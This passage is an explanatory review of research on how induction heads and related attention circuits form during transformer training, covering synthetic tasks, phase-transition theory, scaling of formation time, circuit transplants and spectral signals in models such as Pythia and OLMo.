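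This is 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs, but zero if every label appears in every context. Picking a label from the context at random is then no better than picking any label at random, so the classifier has no easy strategy to learn first. When Reddy tried this with eight labels, only two of six runs learned the in-context solution.

### When a simpler solution causes delay

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a case where an easy first lesson seems to slow learning down. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of two or three symbols. Each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and the model has to estimate them from the context. If symbol $j$ has followed symbol $i$ in $c_{ij}$ of $N_i$ cases and there are $k$ symbols, the best estimate is roughly

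$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

After "1 2 1 2 1 2 1", for example, "2" has followed "1" three times out of three, so its estimated probability is 4/5. A model that only counted single symbols would give "1" a slightly higher probability, because "1" has occurred four times and "2" three times.

The researchers measured progress by comparing the model's predictions with those of three strategies. The model first gave all symbols equal probability, then followed the single-symbol counts, and then switched quickly to the pair counts. By the end, its first layer attended to the previous token, and its second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Together, the two layers form an induction head that collects statistics instead of copying one token.

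When the researchers changed the training data so that single-symbol counts were useless, the model learned the pair counts faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. Relying on single-symbol counts as a shortcut therefore probably delayed the better solution. In Reddy's task, by contrast, the shortcut trains the classifier, which the final solution also needs. That may explain why the results differ, but both experiments removed the shortcut by changing the data, which could have affected learning in other ways.

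Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model agrees with the backward order, in which the second layer learns before the first, because the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its final weights. The analysis also predicts that the first layer temporarily attends more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only attention to the immediately preceding token is useful. The trained transformers showed the same pattern.

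### Three circuits on the way to inferring a task

In all these tasks, the context contains the answer or the statistics that determine it. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) changed Reddy's setup so that the model can't copy the answer from the context. They used three tasks, each with its own way of assigning labels to items. The context shows four items labeled under one task, and the model has to work out which task it is to label a different item under the same task. The model again has two attention layers with an MLP classifier on top, and it passed through three circuits during training.

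| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The target attends to itself | The target attends to itself | The target only |
| About 75% | The target attends to the labels | The target attends to itself | The target and the set of labels |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | The target attends to the labels | The pairs of items and labels |

The progress measures are the attention weights named in the table, which changed sharply whenever accuracy jumped. The second circuit is the least obvious because it ignores which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explain it using a simpler version with two tasks and a different label for every item. The target has two possible labels, one for each task. If one of them already belongs to an item in the context, the other must be right. With $K$ items, this happens with probability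 $4/(K-1)$, and trained models reached the accuracy this predicts.

Exclusion can't explain most of the 75% in the main experiment, though. With 64 items the probability is only about 6%, and items can share labels there. More likely, random assignment makes some labels more common in one task than in another, so the labels are evidence of which task applies.

With several heads per layer, different heads formed different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose more smoothly, although the progress measures for individual heads still jumped. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the circuits developed smoothly.

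### Softmax and linear attention

The product argument explains a fast change, but not a truly discontinuous one. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, asked whether a single part can change discontinuously. Their model has one layer and one head, and at each position it must output the previous token of a random sequence. They describe its attention pattern as a mixture of two patterns:

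$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{n} + c_2\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf{1}$ is a table of ones that spreads attention evenly, and $S$ attends only to the previous token. For each amount of training data, they calculated the most probable mixture given the data and a preference for small weights.

With softmax attention, the weights sum to one, so only one of the two numbers is free. The calculation then has two solutions, one with nearly even attention and one that copies. At about 300 training sequences, the copying solution becomes better and the attention pattern jumps to it, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

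Linear attention uses the scores directly, without a softmax. Evenly spread attention first grows continuously from zero, in a second-order transition that the theory places at about 23 sequences. From about 320 sequences, attention shifts gradually to the previous token. Both kinds of attention need more data for longer sequences, but the requirement grows more slowly with softmax, like $n \ln^2 n$, than with linear attention, like $n^{3/2} V^{1/2}$, where $V$ is the number of different tokens. Networks trained in the usual way agreed well with both predictions, although the linear-attention results include only runs that found the best solution.

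Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax models appears without warning. But their theory compares models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model through training, and it covers only the previous-token part of the circuit. When Singh and colleagues supplied that part's attention pattern ready-made, the full circuit still formed abruptly, so a discontinuity in that part can't fully explain the sudden change.

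### Timing in models trained on real text

The interventions described so far all used synthetic sequences. Experiments with real text have examined what determines the timing, whether a ready-made circuit removes the wait, and whether a head changes measurably before it performs its function. They have not tested the backward order or the contrast between softmax and linear attention.

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per text). They recorded when the heads' scores on repeated random tokens began to rise. The number of training tokens needed was close to

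$$e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference, although extra heads had sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' small model.

When the training text had fewer repeated word pairs, the scores began to rise at about the same point but rose more slowly. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the passages contained such repetitions, or when the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

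### Supplying a circuit to a language model

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, supplied an induction circuit to a 127-million-parameter model before training it on English web text. The circuit came from a donor model with the same architecture, already trained on 100 million words. The researchers discarded the donor's embeddings and output layer so that no knowledge of particular tokens could carry over directly. After 30 million words of training, the full donor was well ahead of a model that started from random weights. The table shows how much of this lead a randomly initialized model gained from parts of the donor.

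| Copied from the donor | Share of the lead |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |
| All six heads without the first layer | 15% |

Resetting the first layer and the six heads in the donor left only 6% of its lead. The first layer matters because its MLP writes nearly the same vector at every position. With rotary position encoding, a later head that reads only this vector can attend purely by distance, as a previous-token head must. The large benefit from the previous-token heads also fits the backward order, because if these heads normally form last, supplying them should save the most time.

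The copied weights could also have contained general knowledge of language, so the researchers built the circuit by hand, using only a few statistics measured on the donor. It recovered 102% of the lead, which is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the circuit's function. But the advantage is temporary. The best English donor lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 45% after 10 million words, but by only about 1% after 300 million. The random model had formed its own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words.

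### Spectral signs of a forming circuit

Progress measures usually require knowing what a head will end up doing. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, May 2026) proposes a signal that can be computed without this knowledge. For each head and checkpoint, Xu collects the head's outputs on many prompts and computes their participation ratio. This is the effective rank from the discussion of dead features, but with squared singular values, so $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. A head that always writes in the same direction has a ratio of 1. Heads that keep a high ratio through much of training are candidates for a circuit. Xu then checks where these heads attend and tests whether removing them hurts performance more than removing random heads from the same layers.

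The best test used a 51-million-parameter model that learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one training run, four first-layer heads stood out in the signal around step 800, just as the ability appeared. Removing them from the trained model lowered accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. In five more runs, the models learned the task with different heads, which also stood out in the signal.

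The signal is less specific in larger models. In models with about a billion active parameters, the top-ranked heads include early heads whose outputs vary with the text but which play no part in induction. The intact models also got only 1% to 5% of answers right on the induction test, so removing heads could not lower their scores much.

A companion paper from June, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), follows three such models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, through ten checkpoints each. A head's selectivity is its attention to the token that induction would select, divided by the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly. These are the figures for Pythia's strongest induction head.

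| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu reports that selectivity took about 12 times as many tokens to pass the threshold of 50 as the ratio took to rise. But there is no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, so the true factor could be as low as two. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, applied to Pythia's batch and context size, predicts that induction scores begin to rise at about 0.8 billion tokens. Still, the ratio rose first in all ten induction heads examined, by at least one checkpoint. Those heads were chosen because they ended up doing induction, though, so the result doesn't show how often a rising ratio is not followed by induction.

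The same checkpoints show that a circuit can keep its function while its heads change. The heads that first passed the induction threshold and those that passed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less. In Pythia, a head that was not selective when the circuit formed reached a selectivity of 113 by the end. Tracing only the final heads back through training would miss those that dropped out.

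Removing some heads still hurt induction even after they had stopped passing the test for induction heads. These heads had come to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing heads that had instead come to attend mainly to the first token no longer hurt induction.
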